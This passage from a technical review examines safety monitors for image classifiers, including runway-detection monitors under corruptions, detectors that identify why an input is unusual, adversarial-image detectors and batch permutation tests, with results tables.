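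The position monitor is still useful because it is meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for, whether or not the network's predictions are correct outside them. But most of the combined system's safety gain came from rejecting more images, rather than from choosing well which images to reject.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the same images in five ways at three levels of severity. They left out the position monitor, which cannot detect changes to the image. Each cell for a monitor gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, in that order. The table omits the middle severity level.

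| Corruption | Errors without monitors | Image monitor | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.043 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.215 / 0.085 |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur, mild | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.173 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.192 / 0.082 |
| Defocus blur, severe | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.000 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.486 / 0.154 |
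| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Frosted-glass blur, mild | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.220 / 0.144 | 0.049 / 0.223 / 0.092 |
| Frosted-glass blur, severe | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.124 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.324 / 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

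With mild noise, the image monitor stopped every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images, which amounts to switching the system off. Rejecting nearly every image is sensible under severe noise, where the network is wrong four times out of five. But under severe fog, the network was still right on about 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct answers too.

When the image monitor is more selective, it rejects inputs based on their corruption rather than on whether the prediction is wrong. In mild fog, it rejected 37% of the wrong predictions and 41% of the correct ones, so it did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. In mild defocus blur, it rejected 30% of the wrong predictions and 35% of the correct ones.

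The model monitor did better on blur and fog but failed on noise. At the highest noise level, it rejected only 6% of the errors but 46% of the right answers. A likely reason is that it examines each runway the network reports. If noise prevents the network from finding any runway, the monitor has no output to examine and can't reject the error.

Adding the model monitor to the image monitor helped most where the image monitor rejected the fewest images. At the middle level of frosted-glass blur, it raised the safety gain from 0.060 to 0.112 and the availability cost from 0.134 to 0.214. It made no difference for severe brightness, defocus blur and noise, because the image monitor had already rejected every image. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach, and conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

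### Can a score reveal why an input is unusual?

An operator may want to block the sender if an alarm was caused by an adversarial image, but wait for conditions to clear if it was caused by fog. An alarm based on a single score does not distinguish these cases.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that common detectors give to five kinds of unusual input for CIFAR-10 classifiers: images attacked with FGSM, mirrored images, images with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. Most detectors separated these fairly well from ordinary images, with average AUROCs around 0.8, but the scores of the five kinds overlapped heavily. Attacked and mirrored images tended to score closest to ordinary ones, whichever detector was used, so a moderately high score could come from an attack or from harmless mirroring.

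They also prove that some overlap is unavoidable for any single score. Suppose many different images all score 0.6. Some of them can become more common and others rarer without changing how often 0.6 occurs. Different kinds of data can therefore produce the same distribution of scores, and no threshold will tell them apart. The proof shows that such kinds of data exist, but not that attacks and fog are an example, which is why the measured overlap matters.

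Combining several scores works better than using one. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network on labelled examples of each kind of input to identify the kind from its scores. With five kinds, random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Scores used | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary detector | 32–53% | 17–23% |
| All ordinary detectors together | 71% | 34% |
| DISC | 71% | 62% |

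The paper's own method, DISC, adds different amounts of noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, visible structure, texture and other measures. It uses many measures because different changes show up in different places. An attack barely changes the pixels but strongly changes the activity inside the classifier, while a few black pixels may change the pixel values a lot but barely affect that activity.

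On CIFAR-10, DISC has no real advantage over combining existing scores, which is simpler and probably good enough there. DISC does much better than the combined scores on ImageNet, but the five kinds of input in that test did not include attacks, so the 62% is not evidence that DISC can tell an attack from a natural shift in large photographs. The trained network also needs examples of every cause in advance. Gorbett and Blanchard's detectors, which separated kinds of faulty input very well, had such examples too.

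### Detectors tested on attacks and harmless changes

A detector meant only for attacks should not flag natural shifts. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) try to achieve this in *Provable Adversarial Detection* by comparing two representations of each image. The first is the classifier's features, where an attack moves the image towards a wrong class. The second is a copy of the image in which every pixel value is rounded up or down to a prime number according to a secret key. Small changes to the image should affect this copy less. The detector measures how much the image's neighbours differ between the two representations. On CIFAR-10, it separated clean from attacked images with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks.

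Kaul and colleagues tested the detector with Gaussian noise to check that it does not react to just any disturbance. They report 96.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99, which they take to mean that the detector does not mistake noise for an attack. The figures support that reading if they come from separating noisy images from attacked ones, but if they come from separating noisy images from clean ones, the detector flags noise almost every time. The results table does not show which images counted as positive. The benchmark they used also includes many other corruptions, but they report results only for noise.

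A deeper difficulty with the comparison is that some of the thirteen attacks are changes that corruption benchmarks treat as natural. The thirteenth attack, on which accuracy fell to 85.7%, is Gaussian blur, and another is a rotation by 8 degrees. An alarm on a slightly blurred photograph is therefore a success in this study but would be a false alarm in a test of whether the detector ignores natural shifts.

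### Testing a batch instead of a single image

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, avoid judging images one at a time. Their method compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean images and decides whether the two differ more than chance would explain. It uses two statistics. *Variance discrepancy* compares how widely the classifier's features spread within each set:

VD = (V_reference − V_batch)².

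The other, *perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* (PCD), adds random noise to each image many times, records how its features vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets.

The threshold comes from a permutation test. With 100 reference images and a batch of 50, the program pools all 150, splits them at random into new groups of 100 and 50, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this, say, 100 times. If at most 4 of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the program flags the batch as suspicious. When the batch comes from the same source as the reference set, this procedure raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, a guarantee that ordinary single-image detectors lack.

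The guarantee does not cover harmless shifts, because the test detects a difference between two sets whether or not an attack caused it. Zhou and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs on which classifiers do somewhat worse than on the original test set. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and PCD flagged 7.77%, compared with the 5% allowed for ordinary batches. Both flagged every batch of PGD images with a budget of 4/255.

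The CIFAR-10.1 batches and the attacked batches had such different values that a higher threshold could separate them. With a threshold that flags only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, variance discrepancy caught 99.93% of the attacked batches and PCD caught 99.57%. This is much clearer evidence than the noise test, but it covers only one mild shift and one attack. A batch of foggy images could differ from the reference set far more than CIFAR-10.1 does.

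It is also debatable whether an alarm on CIFAR-10.1 is false. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the original test images makes about six errors in a batch of 50 new ones, instead of two or three. Someone looking for attacks would call the alarm false, but it might be welcome to someone monitoring for a drop in accuracy.

Batches help because weak evidence adds up, but only if enough of the images are attacked. Zhou and colleagues mixed PGD images with a budget of 8/255 into clean ones and measured how often the combined test flagged the batch:

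| Attacked images in the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When 2% of the images are attacked, the detection rate is not far above the false alarm rate. In theory, if the proportion of attacked images halves, keeping the same detection rate takes about four times as much data, and the reference set has to grow too. Here the reference set stayed at 100 images, which limits how much a larger batch can improve detection.

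Attackers who know about the test can weaken it, though how much depends on the attack. An adapted version of PGD hardly affected the combined test on batches of 20 or more. An adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, which made much smaller changes to the images, reduced detection to 44.8% of batches of 50 attacked images. The same kind of attack completely evaded PFD, a recent detector for single images. These two results are not directly comparable because the first is measured over batches and the second over single images. A system that has to act on each image would also have acted on many of the 50 before the batch test raised an alarm.

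A landing aircraft's camera produces a series of similar pictures of one runway, so a batch of them would differ from a varied reference set even without an attack. Batch tests are better suited to a service that receives unrelated images from many users, because such a service can slow down or inspect suspicious traffic.

For such a service, Zhou and colleagues suggest running the batch test first, then using a single-image detector to find the attacked images in any batch the test flags. This could avoid many of the false alarms that single-image detectors raise when attacks are rare. But the batch test usually misses rare attacks. It flagged only 6.7% of batches of 1,000 images when 1% of the images were attacked.
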